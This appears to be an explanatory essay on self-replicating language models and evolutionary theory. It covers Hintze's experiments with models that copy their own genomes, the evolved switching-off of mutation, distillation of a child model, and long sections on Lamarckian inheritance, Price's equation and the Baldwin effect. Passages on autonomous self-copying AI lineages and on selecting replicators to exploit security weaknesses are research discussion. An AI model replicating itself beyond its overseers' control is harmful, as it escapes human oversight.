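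This meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. However, the experiment covered only one population, and Hintze had built the ancestor so that small changes could improve it. A fault in the computer cluster also deprived 39 organisms of their offspring in the first generation, which makes fitness at the start look lower than it was. The result shows that a language model's own copying errors can supply useful variation, but gives little indication of how often they would do so in a genome not designed this way.

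An earlier version of the experiment favored parents in proportion to how little computation they used for training, regardless of whether their offspring worked. One mutant's arithmetic lines were so damaged that it hardly trained its network at all. Because it used so little computation, it was chosen as a parent 99 times out of 100 in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population was extinct in generation 18.

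### What selection maintains and what drifts

Accurate copying is useful to any replicator. Hintze also wanted to know whether a replicating model could become good at something other than copying, and what would happen to parts of the genome that did not affect success. Running populations for hundreds of generations would have taken too much computation, so he followed single lines of descent. At every step, a program tested several children and continued the line from the best one, even if the parent had been better.

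In one lineage, the task was to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The player had four sensors with a gap in the middle, and it also had a tiny memory because one sensor reading could not distinguish the two sizes. In the genome, 64 letters set the player's move for each combination of sensor readings and memory. The ancestor's letters were random, and it handled just under half of the 80 test blocks correctly. The best possible player without memory would handle 77.5%. The lineage passed that mark within 8 steps and played perfectly at step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor.

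Ordinary sampling errors would probably have been far too slow for this. Hintze wrote the trainer to use eight versions of the network's genome that differed only by random changes among the 64 letters. The network therefore learned to make uncertain predictions for those letters and confident ones for everything else. A typical child differed from its parent in about four of the letters, and its copying code usually stayed intact. Similarly, some disease-causing bacteria have regions of DNA that mutate much more often than the rest.

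The language model did not improve the search. When Hintze ran the same selection procedure on the 64 letters alone, with a simple program making the random changes, performance improved about as fast. An outside program also scored the players and chose the parents, so this experiment was closer to breeding than the one with the population of 100. Hintze infers that someone could select a small replicator to exploit a security weakness instead of catching blocks. The worry is reasonable, but the block task gave partial credit on 80 separate tests, and many security weaknesses may give none until an attack works.

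Two other lineages carried text that had no effect on which child won. In one, the text was an abridged Ambrose Bierce short story about a chess-playing machine. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title, many words were misspelled, and two large deletions had cut it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. The same lineage reduced the resources needed to make a copy more than 20,000-fold, partly by losing the network component that relates different parts of a text to each other. A model that only outputs one memorised string doesn't need that component.

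The other lineage carried 100 questions with answers, such as the capital of France, and its networks trained to answer them. The first organism answered all 100. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated, and the lineage could answer 84 of the questions.

Parts of the copying system also deteriorated when success did not depend on them. In the block-catching lineage, where only the game score counted, a mutation at step 2 doubled the resources needed for each copy and persisted. At step 97, another mutation damaged the mechanism that varied the letters, leaving it unable to produce three of the twelve possible letters. Knowledge and useful habits in a self-copying model would be just as prone to drift if they did not help it leave copies.

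### When the weights are the genome

All these models had to train every offspring from scratch. Copying the weights directly takes much less computation, and a program can add variation by changing a few of them at random. Hintze tested this with networks of 10,761 weights. Each network wrote a string that contained both the program for copying and mutating its weights and the instructions for playing the block game. The offspring inherited the altered weights and wrote a string of its own. An error in the string could affect how an organism played or built its offspring, but only changes to the weights could be inherited.

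Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The players started at 50% on the block game and improved to an average of only 57 to 60%. The best population reached 77%. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out. At the three lower rates, the share of organisms that could reproduce fell from about 90% to between 26% and 75%.

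A random change to the weights could alter anything the network wrote. About 70% of the string was copying code, so most changes that had any effect damaged the organism's ability to reproduce, and very few improved how it played. The block-catching lineage had succeeded because only the letters that controlled the player varied.

At the highest mutation rate, 12 populations stopped mutating. Each had independently acquired a mutation that made its networks write a comment sign in the middle of the instruction that altered the weights. The computer ignores whatever follows a comment sign, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. Hintze then tried to prevent this by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. He ran 80 more populations under this rule, and all died out.

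### Why selection favours perfect copying

Selection can favour a lineage that stops mutating, even though the lineage can no longer improve, because mutation does harm in every generation and its benefits come late, if at all.

Suppose two lineages are identical except that one copies itself exactly and the other loses 28% of its offspring to lethal errors, as Hintze's first genome did. Each generation, the ratio of exact copiers to mutators grows by a factor of 1/0.717, or about 1.4. If the two lineages start out equally common, the exact copier is 28 times as common after ten generations. The mutating lineage can win only if a large enough improvement arises in it before it disappears.

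Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, studied this conflict in Avida. They first let populations evolve for about 15,000 generations at 15 different fixed mutation rates. The populations with about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation ended up fittest. When the rate itself could evolve, it ended far below this best value, whether it started above or below it. Rates that started above the best value passed through it on the way down. The populations with evolving rates ended up much less fit than those fixed at the best rate.

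Organisms with the best long-term mutation rate also competed against otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The non-mutating organisms won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations.

Periodic changes in the environment, which might be expected to reward variation, did not alter the result in Avida, but the shape of the fitness landscape did. In a simplified world where each small step towards a better genotype was itself an improvement, evolution found nearly the best mutation rate. When Clune and colleagues added wide valleys, so that a lineage had to get worse before it could get better, evolution failed to find that rate. Selection therefore doesn't always drive mutation rates too low, but it does when improvements take a long time to find, which is probably common in software.

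Neural networks show the same tendency. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to recognise handwritten digits and to copy a 100-bit description of its own design. How well it recognised digits determined how many offspring it had. The average number of errors per copy fell 175-fold, to 0.04, but had not reached zero when the experiment ended. Some mutations that improved copying made digit recognition slightly worse, because a heritable setting divided training effort between the two tasks.

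Checking and repairing DNA also takes organisms time and energy. And once errors are very rare, making them rarer still gives such a small advantage that random drift outweighs it. Hintze argues that, for these reasons, selection lowers an organism's mutation rate only to a floor above zero.

Software has no such floor. Copying a file exactly takes a computer no more work than copying it badly, and *Novelty and imitation within the brain* notes that copying in computer models can be as precise as the modeller likes. Even when the box forced models to reproduce by sampling, two of the seven working genomes written by other AI models made the network's likeliest outputs even likelier before sampling, which makes errors much rarer. This required no selection, because the instructions were to make a faithful copy.

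Hintze concludes that evolution in self-copying language models may limit itself. The argument is convincing for a lineage that varies only through copying errors and can switch them off. However, the evidence that evolution stops completely comes from 12 populations of tiny networks under the heaviest mutation he tried. A model that copies itself exactly may also keep spreading for a long time, and a lineage that has stopped evolving can still lose to a better one that arose elsewhere. Perfect copying prevents only accidental changes, so people or other programs can still modify the copies.

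### Teaching a child what its parent knows

The networks in these experiments had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights and encoded little beyond their own genomes. A useful language model encodes far more knowledge than it could write into a genome. To pass that knowledge on without copying its weights, it would in practice have to train its offspring by distillation.

Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model with 600 million weights. The model could not write a replicating genome, so he first fine-tuned it to recite a 14,258-byte one. When run, this genome makes the parent generate a large body of text and trains a child on it from scratch. At each point in the text, the child learns the parent's probabilities for every possible next token (a short piece of text), not just the token the parent picked. The child also trains repeatedly on the genome.

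The largest child trained on about 2.4 billion tokens, which took two days on a rented data-centre processor or three days on a consumer graphics card. It copied the genome well. In one test, 13 of its 16 offspring genomes were viable, and 11 of those were exact copies.

The child inherited much less of its parent's knowledge. Hintze measured how much of the parent's margin over random guessing the child kept on seven standard tests, and the average was 36%. For example, if a parent scored 65% on a test where guessing gives 25%, a child that scored 39% would have kept 14 of the parent's 40 points, or 35%. The child's best result was on science questions that came with a supporting paragraph, where it kept 78% of the margin. It kept none on the hardest set of science questions.

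| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Success rate on easy programming tasks | 81% | 39% |
| Success rate on medium programming tasks | 64% | 14% |
| Success rate on hard programming tasks | 34% | 0% |

The child could still recall half of the facts the parent was surest of, but only a quarter of the others. It also predicted the parent's next token most reliably in text like the parent's own output.

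Earlier research had led Hintze to expect something like this. When models train on the output of other models over many generations, they first lose rare information and eventually collapse, unless fresh human data keeps coming in. Sampling accounts for much of the loss. Suppose a parent mentions an obscure fact in one out of every million texts, and the child learns from a million of its texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. If the child never learns it, the child's own texts will not contain it, and later generations trained on those texts cannot learn it. Giving the child the parent's full next-word probabilities helps, but only at the points that the generated texts reach.

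The experiment cannot determine how much of the loss had this cause. The parent trained on about 36 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times as many as the child, so much of the gap may exist only because the child needed longer training. When Hintze extended the curves, the best-fitting one levelled off at 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line fitted the measurements equally well. He also measured losses over only one generation. The single grandchild he trained, on much less text, had no viable offspring, so no real language model has yet kept such a lineage going.

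Computing time is the other obstacle. Hintze estimates that a child trained on 10 billion tokens would answer 57 of the 100 factual questions and take 10 to 16 days to produce. A population of 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Large companies have far more computing power, but they can also copy a weight file much faster without losing any information.

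No current model has both abilities that this kind of reproduction requires. The smallest model that wrote a working genome has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the one that Hintze could barely manage to copy by teaching. Cheaper hardware and more efficient training could close that gap. Hintze also proposes, but did not test, copying a model's weights and then fine-tuning the copy, which could avoid the computation that teaching requires while still introducing variation.

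## What makes inheritance Lamarckian

When a company fine-tunes a model and then copies it, every copy has what the original learned. This is the usual software example of Lamarckian inheritance. But people who write about evolving software also use "Lamarckian" for other things, and some disputes about whether software evolution is Lamarckian are about what the word means.

### One word for three processes

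"Lamarckian" can refer to at least three processes:

- Write-back: an individual changes during its lifetime, and its offspring inherit the change. A company might train a model further on the results of its own work and then copy the new weights.
- Directed variation: new variants are more likely than chance to be improvements. A programmer might find a fault in a program and correct it in the next version.
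- Transfer between unrelated lineages: a lineage picks up heritable material from another that is not its ancestor. A program might gain a block of code from an unrelated program.

Any of these can happen without the others. The corrected program is a directed variant, but the old version had not learned anything it could pass on. Borrowed code may be useless to the program receiving it. Write-back can do harm, because a model may pick up faults in further training and its copies will inherit them. Only write-back matches what biologists call the inheritance of acquired characteristics, so "Lamarckian inheritance" is best kept for it.

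*Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (Thomsen and Rasmussen, 2023) calls the evolution of a self-driving car's physical parts Darwinian, because a mechanic can only exchange a part for an identical one, and the evolution of its software Lamarckian, because the software can change at any time. If engineers write the update, calling it Lamarckian confuses directed variation with write-back, because the car has not acquired anything by driving. The change would be write-back if the software had learned from its own driving and new cars came with what it learned.

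*Dismantling Lamarckism* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) similarly criticizes economists who call a firm Lamarckian merely because it adapts. A firm that changes its routines has acquired a trait, but nothing is inherited until another firm receives those routines from it.

### Lamarck's two laws

Lamarck published his theory in *Philosophie Zoologique* in 1809, fifty years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. The theory contains two laws, which Thomsen and Rasmussen quote in translation. The first is that frequent use strengthens and enlarges an organ in any animal that is still developing, while permanent disuse weakens the organ until it disappears. The second is that the young inherit these gains and losses, provided that both sexes, or at least the parents, have acquired them. In the standard example, giraffes stretch to reach high leaves, their necks grow slightly longer, and their calves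 inherit the added length.

Lamarck thought that the environment changes bodies indirectly. Koonin and Wolf (2009) explain in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* that, in his view, a new environment gives animals new needs, the needs lead to new habits, and the habits change the body. He also believed that life has an innate tendency to become more complex, which biologists no longer accept. According to Hodgson and Knudsen, Georges Cuvier, a hostile critic, was the source of the popular idea that Lamarck's animals evolve by wanting to.

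Lamarck did not invent the second law either. Koonin and Wolf call it the folk wisdom of his day, and *Who's afraid of epigenetics?* points out that Darwin's grandfather Erasmus had defended the inheritance of acquired habits in 1794. Charles Darwin accepted it too, and relied on it more in later editions of the *Origin*. The contrast between Lamarckian and Darwinian theories of heredity therefore became sharp only after Darwin's death.

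### Why organisms rarely write back what they acquire

In the 1880s, the biologist August Weismann argued that the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, is separate from the rest of the body. The germ line produces a new body in every generation, but changes in the body do not get back into the germ line, a restriction known as Weismann's barrier. A blacksmith cannot pass on the muscle he builds through work, because no sperm cell descends from a muscle cell.

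Weismann also cut off the tails of rodents and found that their young had tails of normal length. Koonin and Wolf think this experiment did not test Lamarck's claim, because Lamarck had written about useful changes that come from using an organ. People also already knew that mutilations such as circumcision have no effect on the next generation.

Bacteria have no separate germ line, but a second obstacle to Lamarckian inheritance applies to all cells. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, but it has no general way to turn a change in its proteins back into a change in its DNA. Molecular biologists call this one-way flow the central dogma. Koonin (2012) argues in *Does the central dogma still stand?* that prions, which are proteins whose shape can be inherited, are an exception. A useful trait that first depends on a prion can later become fixed in the genes. Prions seem to be common in fungi,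 but they do not give cells a general way to record what has happened to them.

Hodgson and Knudsen imagine a "Planet Lamarck", where a channel from body to genes lets giraffes inherit their parents' stretched necks, and they find three further problems.

The first is translation. The giraffe's body would have to identify the genes that affect neck length and change them in the right direction without disturbing anything else. Most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect several traits, so an error might produce larger feet instead. Hodgson and Knudsen remark that the environment would have to act like an expert redesigning software.

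Another problem is that Lamarckian inheritance would pass on damage. Animals acquire injuries, rheumatism and failing eyesight as well as long necks, and a calf that inherited all of these would be worse off than one that inherited none of them. Some filter would have to block the harmful changes, and only natural selection could plausibly have produced it. Hodgson and Knudsen quote Dawkins's remark that Lamarckian theory can explain adaptation only by "riding on the back of the Darwinian theory".

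Finally, a genome contains instructions for conditions that a particular animal never meets. If each animal rewrote its genome to suit its own life, its descendants could lose instructions that earlier generations had needed in a drought or an epidemic.

These three problems are reasons to expect write-back to be rare in nature. They do not depend on how DNA works, so any system that writes back what it learns has to solve them.

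### Epigenetic inheritance

Organisms pass on more than their DNA sequence. In epigenetic inheritance, offspring receive chemical marks or RNA molecules that affect how active their genes are, while the sequence stays the same. Some biologists call this neo-Lamarckism.

Koonin and Wolf describe how many organisms respond to a viral infection by making short RNA molecules that match the virus's genes and help to silence them. Some species multiply these molecules, and the resistance can last for several generations. The molecules do not become part of the genome, so Koonin and Wolf treat this as Lamarckian epigenetic inheritance, distinct from genetic inheritance.

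This at least resembles write-back, because the parent responds to infection first and its offspring then receive part of that response. Nobody knows whether anything similar happens with Lamarck's use and disuse. *Modern physiology vindicates Darwin's dream*, which is sympathetic to Lamarck, notes that physiologists have identified RNA molecules through which exercise changes muscle, but leaves open whether such changes can reach the next generation. Duration also matters, because an acquired change that fades after a few generations gives later generations little to build on.

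### The dispute over CRISPR

The most disputed case is CRISPR, an immune system of bacteria and similar microbes. When a virus invades, proteins cut out a short piece of its DNA and insert it into a particular place in the bacterium's genome. The cell then makes RNA copies of the insert. If the same virus returns, the RNA guides an enzyme to the matching stretch of viral DNA, and the enzyme cuts it apart. The bacterium's descendants inherit the insert and the immunity.

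Koonin and Wolf proposed three criteria for a Lamarckian change. Something in the environment must cause a heritable change in the genome, the change must affect specific genes, and it must be an adaptation to whatever caused it. CRISPR seemed to meet all three, and they called it genuinely Lamarckian.

*Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity* (Koonin and Wolf, 2016) describes later experiments that complicate the case for calling this immunity Lamarckian. Researchers disabled the cutting enzyme in the bacterium *Streptococcus thermophilus* so that cells that inserted pieces of their own DNA would survive long enough to be counted. The overwhelming majority of inserts came from the cell's own genome. With a working enzyme, such cells would attack their own DNA and die, and only the few that happened to insert viral DNA would survive the infection, which is random variation followed by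 selection.

In *Escherichia coli*'s version of the system, inserts from foreign DNA outnumbered those from the cell's own DNA by 100 to 1,000 times. The proteins take pieces mainly from places where DNA copying has stalled, and small, fast-copying invaders have many more such places than the bacterium's own genome. Koonin and Wolf still call this version Lamarckian and the other one Darwinian or nearly so. They conclude that the two modes are the ends of a continuum, and that a mechanism's position on it depends on how strongly it biases mutations towards useful ones.

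Many biologists reject the label even for the *E. coli* version. *Lamarckian Illusions* (2015) calls the return of Lamarck "unjustified and misleading". Woolley, Parke and Kelley (2019), in *Striving for clarity about the “Lamarckian” nature of CRISPR-Cas systems*, distinguish three senses in which CRISPR might be Lamarckian, and argue that only the strongest, in which evolution is directed towards a goal, would be hard to fit into a Darwinian account. CRISPR is not Lamarckian in that sense, so they see no value in the word. They add that people could produce non-Darwinian, directed evolution by using CRISPR to edit human genes.

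Pradeu (2019), in *Philosophy of CRISPR-Cas*, summarises this debate and describes critics who prefer the term "directed mutation", which seems the best description. Write-back would require the bacterium to become resistant first and then record that resistance in its genes. In CRISPR, the genome changes first, and the inserted DNA makes the bacterium resistant. Koonin and Wolf can avoid this objection only by counting the environment as part of an extended phenotype, which greatly stretches the idea of an acquired characteristic.

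Pradeu mentions a reply from one supporter, Sophie Veigl, who identifies a narrower Lamarckian process within CRISPR. Some systems acquire new inserts while attacking a virus they already recognise, so the cell's existing defence contributes to the heritable change. This brings the process closer to Lamarck's law of use.

Koonin and Wolf also call the transfer of genes between bacteria Lamarckian, because the transferred gene comes from the environment and is useful there. For example, a bacterium that meets an antibiotic may survive only if it picks up a resistance gene from another cell, often of a different species. But the gene already conferred resistance before the transfer. The biologist Anthony Poole objects that nothing Lamarckian has happened at the level of the gene, which has simply spread to a new host. Koonin and Wolf largely concede this, and reply that Lamarckian evolution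 appears only at the level of whole organisms.

Some biologists use a weaker label, "quasi-Lamarckian", for mutations induced by stress. John Cairns and his colleagues placed bacteria that could not digest the sugar lactose where they had nothing else to eat. Mutations that restored the ability became much more common, and Cairns suggested that lactose was causing the specific mutations the bacteria needed. Later work showed that starvation was raising the mutation rate in many parts of the genome, so the stress affected when mutations occurred but did not select the useful ones in advance.

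### Inheritance or contagion?

CRISPR at least has an obvious genotype. In culture and software, deciding what counts as one is half the problem, and Hodgson and Knudsen argue that nobody can call a process Lamarckian without doing so. They break Lamarckian inheritance into two steps:

1. A characteristic that an individual has developed alters its own genotype, so that the instructions for that characteristic become stronger.
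2. The individual's offspring inherit the altered instructions.

Without a genotype, the first step has nothing to alter, and we cannot distinguish inheritance from infection. A mother with influenza can pass on to her child something she acquired during her life, but biologists would not call that Lamarckian. Laughter spreading around a room is similar, because the people who join in could already laugh, and the noise only prompts them to.

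David Hull raised a related objection in 1982, which Hodgson and Knudsen discuss at length. People often call cultural evolution Lamarckian because a person can improve an idea and teach the improved version to others. Hull replied that "social learning is not an instance of the inheritance of acquired characters", because ideas in culture correspond to genes. On his account, someone who improves an idea has changed a replicator, and those who learn it receive the changed replicator, so no characteristic has been written back into a replicator.

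Hodgson and Knudsen then test the case of habits, treating a habit as a kind of genotype and the behaviour it produces as the phenotype. Suppose Anna sorts her post every morning until it becomes a habit. Her behaviour has then altered her genotype, which is the first step. Ben watches her and eventually forms the same habit. But Ben copied what Anna did, and he would have copied it just as well if she had never formed the habit, so the change in her genotype made no difference to what he received. Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that "Lamarckian" is at best a misleading description of cultural evolution, because Lamarckian inheritance needs a fairly direct route from one genotype to the next.

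### Are weights genotype or phenotype?

A computer can copy a model's weights directly, without the copy having to watch how the original behaves, and far more faithfully than one person can copy another's habits. Software may therefore meet the requirements that count against calling culture Lamarckian, provided that something in software really corresponds to genotype and phenotype.

Whether a network's weights count as genotype or phenotype depends on whether the next generation starts from them. When Hintze's networks inherited a text and trained from it, their weights were part of the phenotype, and training corresponded to the growth of a body. When he copied the weights directly instead, they became the genotype, and the text that the network wrote became part of the phenotype.

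| How the next model arises | Genotype | Phenotype | Does it inherit what the last model learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program trains it from arbitrary weights | The training program | Weights and behaviour | No |
| A computer copies the original weights, unchanged by later learning | The original weights | Behaviour, and any changes made while running | No |
| A computer copies the weights after further learning | The weights | Behaviour | Yes, by write-back |
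| It trains on the last model's outputs | Its own weights, once others copy them | Behaviour | Partly, by imitation |

When people copy a fine-tuned model, its weights are both phenotype and genotype, because the training program produced them and the copies start from them. Hodgson and Knudsen say the same about habits, which are phenotype relative to genes and genotype relative to culture.

Some robotics researchers explicitly distinguish Darwinian from Lamarckian inheritance. In the simulations of *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the genotype for a robot's controller is a list of 321 numbers. A newly built robot starts with these values and improves its control by learning. Its offspring inherit the numbers from the genotype in the Darwinian version of the experiment, and some of what the parent learned in the Lamarckian versions. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale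 NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) makes a similar comparison with networks whose weights change while they perform a task. The program either discards the changed weights after testing them or writes them back to the genotype, so a researcher can remove Weismann's barrier by changing a line of code.

A chatbot that runs from a fixed file has the same barrier, because its conversations don't change the file. A company removes the barrier when it trains the model on those conversations and copies the result.

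Hull's objection still partly applies here. If the weights are the replicator, then fine-tuning changes the replicator itself, and the copies inherit that change, as with ideas. The objection holds for a weight that a disk error alters or an engineer edits by hand, because neither change has anything to do with how the model behaved. In most training, however, the model produces an output, the training program compares it with a target or scores it, and the weights change as a result. The model's behaviour is therefore a cause of the change in its weights, which satisfies Hodgson and Knudsen's first step. Copying the file satisfies the second.

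In the giraffe example, the neck grows before the genes change. A network with a single set of weights has no separate body in which a new skill could exist first, and its behaviour improves because its weights change. On Hull's strict reading, fine-tuning such a network can therefore be called a directed mutation. Whether to call it that or Lamarckian inheritance is largely a matter of wording, because both sides agree that performance alters the weights and that copies start from the altered weights. The robots keep the inherited numbers apart from the learned ones, so their inheritance is Lamarckian even on the strict reading.

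Training also deals with the first problem from Planet Lamarck. The training algorithm calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error. Hodgson and Knudsen thought that translating traits back into instructions would be easy only if each trait matched one instruction. Neural networks are a counterexample, since a skill may depend on millions of weights that also affect other skills. The other two problems remain, because training can introduce faults as easily as improvements, and fine-tuning for one task may weaken abilities that the model needs for another. Developers can at least keep the old file, which no animal can do with its old genome.

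Training a student on a teacher's outputs is closer to the case of Anna and Ben. Suppose that a teacher model answers in short sentences only because it was instructed to. A student trained on those answers can learn to write short sentences without any instructions. The teacher's weights never changed, so, as with Anna's habit, nothing had to be written back. By Hodgson and Knudsen's standard this is imitation, even though the student acquires some of what the teacher knows. Imitation carries over only what shows in the outputs, whereas a copied file contains everything that the original learned.

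### Measuring selection and transmission

Once it is clear what the copies inherit, Price's equation can measure how much of a population's change comes from differences in copying and how much from differences between parents and their offspring. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives its usual form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for some trait, such as a model's score on a test, and w is the individual's fitness. A bar marks the population average, so w̄ is mean fitness and Δz̄ is the change in the mean trait from one generation to the next. Δz without a bar is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring.

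Cov(w, z), the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive when individuals with higher scores leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the score makes no difference. E(w Δz) is the average difference between parent and offspring, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls it the transmission term. Dividing the sum of the two terms by w̄ gives the change in the mean trait.

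The equation follows from the definitions. If a type makes up a share q of the parents, its descendants make up a share q′ = qw/w̄ of the next generation, and their trait value is z + Δz. The new mean is the sum of q′(z + Δz) over all types, and the old mean is the sum of qz. The difference between them is

Δz̄ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′Δz

The first sum contains only changes in shares, and the second only changes between parents and offspring. Multiplying both by w̄ gives the two terms above.

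Suppose half the models in a population have a trait value of 0 and a fitness of 1, and the other half have a trait value of 1 and a fitness of 1.5. The models in the first group learn a little before being copied, so their copies start with a trait value of 0.2.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Trait of the parents | 0 | 1 |
| Fitness | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share of the parents | 50% | 50% |
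| Share of the copies | 40% | 60% |
| Trait of the copies | 0.2 | 1 |

Mean fitness is 1.25, and the mean trait starts at 0.5.

- Selection: Cov(w, z) is the mean of w × z minus the product of the two means, or 0.75 − 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Dividing by 1.25 gives 0.10.
- Transmission: E(w Δz) is 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.10. Dividing by 1.25 gives 0.08.

The mean trait therefore rises by 0.18, from 0.5 to 0.68. A direct count gives the same answer, since 40% of the copies have 0.2 and 60% have 1. Transmission adds 0.08 to the mean because the parents that improved by 0.2 left only 40% of the copies. It would have added 0.10 if those parents, which were half of the total, had left half of the copies.

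The comparison has to use the same stage of life for parents and copies, which in the example is when each starts running. If someone measured the parents after they had learned but the copies at the start, the first group would score 0.2 in both generations, and the inherited learning would disappear from the transmission term.

### What the transmission term does not prove

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, shows that the transmission term contains everything except selection, so the 0.08 should not be read as the Lamarckian part of evolution. *Is information a selectable trait?* uses the term for changes that mutations cause, with no learning. The term would also be 0.08 if a fault in the copying program had added 0.2 to every copy of the first group, if an engineer had edited the copies to the same effect, or if the models had passed on nothing and the copies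 had gained the 0.2 from better training data.

Transfer between lineages raises a further difficulty, because a program with code from two sources has two ancestors. Frank's version of the equation lets each ancestor get credit for a fraction of the descendant, but someone has to choose the fractions, and that choice affects how much of the change counts as selection.

A Lamarckian mechanism also doesn't guarantee a positive term. A lineage may write back everything it learns and still get worse if it also loses older abilities, because the term combines gains and losses into a single sum. Researchers need an experiment to find out what contributes to the term. This is often easy in software, where a researcher can start the copies from the original weights instead of the learned ones, keep everything else the same, and see whether the 0.08 disappears.

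The equation defines selection in general and was never meant to predict what a particular population will do. Some critics call it an empty tautology, comparable to a footballer's advice to score more goals than the other team. Gardner answers that this advice is useful to a child who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. His answer seems fair, but a general definition of selection cannot replace a model of how learning works.

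In particular, the equation alone can't predict later generations. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that the equation uses only average trait values, while later generations depend on the full distribution. In the example, 40% of the models now have a trait value of 0.2, and the first round doesn't show how fit such models are.

### Selection and learning in the same population

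The example involved both processes, because the better half of the population left more copies and the worse half improved. Hodgson and Knudsen define Darwinism by variation, inheritance and selection. This definition leaves open where the variation comes from, so it is compatible with Lamarckism, although biologists often present Darwin and Lamarck as rivals. Lamarckism does contradict Weismann's view that offspring cannot inherit acquired characteristics. Darwin himself accepted the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

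*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) builds a mathematical model on this basis with two lineages, one already suited to a new environment and one not. Natural selection still determines each lineage's share of the population, but members of the unsuited lineage can also learn better behaviour and pass it on.

The two processes also affect each other. In a second round of the example, suppose fitness is 1 plus half the trait value, which agrees with the numbers given for both groups. The models with a value of 0.2 then have a fitness of 1.1. Selection adds only 0.057 to the mean in this round, compared with 0.092 if the first group had learned nothing, because learning has made the two groups more alike and left selection less difference to act on. The mean still rises faster than it would without learning, because the first group learns another 0.2, which adds 0.066 through transmission.

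Selection can also improve a trait while imperfect transmission degrades it, until the two effects balance. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* describes this as a common pattern. Models that teach their offspring could reach such a balance if users kept choosing the most knowledgeable ones while each round of teaching lost some of that knowledge. Copying the weights avoids this loss but also passes on acquired faults intact. Those faults become rarer only if the models that have them leave fewer copies or someone trains the faults out.

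## Experiments that compare inherited learning with selection alone

In software, a researcher can run the same population with and without write-back and compare how well each does. In these experiments, write-back usually makes a population adapt faster, but some populations that used it settled on poorer solutions. In one changing environment, the best-adapted population was one whose members inherited nothing their parents had learned.

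A full comparison needs three kinds of population:

- Darwinian: individuals do not learn.
- Baldwinian: individuals learn, and this affects how many offspring they leave, but the offspring do not inherit what they learned.
- Lamarckian: individuals learn, and their offspring inherit some or all of it.

Comparing Darwinian with Baldwinian populations measures the effect of learning, and comparing Baldwinian with Lamarckian populations measures the effect of inheriting what was learned. Many researchers, including roboticists, run only the second comparison and call the Baldwinian population "Darwinian".

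### The Baldwin effect

Learning can speed up evolution even if offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and it is now called the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan simulated it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), and as far as they knew, they were the first to do so.

Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene with the value 1 puts the connection in, a 0 leaves it out, and a question mark leaves it open to learning. Only one of the 2^20 (1,048,576) possible networks helps an organism reproduce, and all the others are equally useless. In each learning trial, the organism tries a random setting of its open connections. It keeps the setting if it produces the good network, and otherwise tries again.

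Without learning, selection cannot favor partly correct sets of genes, because an organism with 19 correct genes leaves no more offspring than one with none. Even an organism that happens to have all 20 will probably not pass on the full combination when it mates with an ordinary partner.

Open genes change this. Suppose every organism gets 1,000 trials and the genes that are not open are all correct. The chance of finding the good network is then:

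| Correct genes | Open genes | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 15 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 62% |
| 15 | 5 | almost 100% |

*Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of correct genes that would otherwise be useless. Organisms that can learn succeed more often when they have more correct genes, so selection can build up those genes gradually. Selection also removes wrong genes, because an organism with even one has no chance of success.

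In the simulation, populations that learned found the good network after far fewer than a million organisms, while populations that did not learn never found it. Some genes stayed open because an organism with only a few open genes learns the right settings for them almost at once and gains little from having them fixed.

The saving depends on a trial using far fewer resources than an organism. At 1,000 trials each, about 1,050 organisms make as many trials as there are possible networks. Hinton and Nowlan also deliberately chose an extreme problem, and they concede that the effect is of little interest where evolution can already improve fitness in small steps.

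Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, found a similar effect in networks that learn facts such as that a canary can fly. In every generation, they trained each network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and scored it. The best networks then had offspring, which started with the parent's weights from before training, plus small random changes. After 4,000 generations, the untrained networks were no better at the task, but they could learn it in 148 epochs, compared with 1,597 for networks without this ancestry.

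The journal's editors called the evidence incomplete. The method also takes a great deal of computation to train one network, since a single line of descent went through 400,000 epochs to save about 1,450 epochs. It would make more sense for a lineage in which every member must relearn the same thing.

### Early tests of write-back

In the early 1990s, David Ackley and Michael Littman tested write-back at Bellcore, a telephone research laboratory, in an experiment Kevin Kelly describes in his book *Out of Control*. Their parallel computer had 16,000 processors, each holding 64 individuals, for a total of about a million. Each individual had a piece of code, called the gene, and a copy of it, called the body. The body changed during the individual's lifetime, and the computer chose parents by how well their bodies solved a problem. Parents passed on the original gene in one run and the altered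 body in the other.

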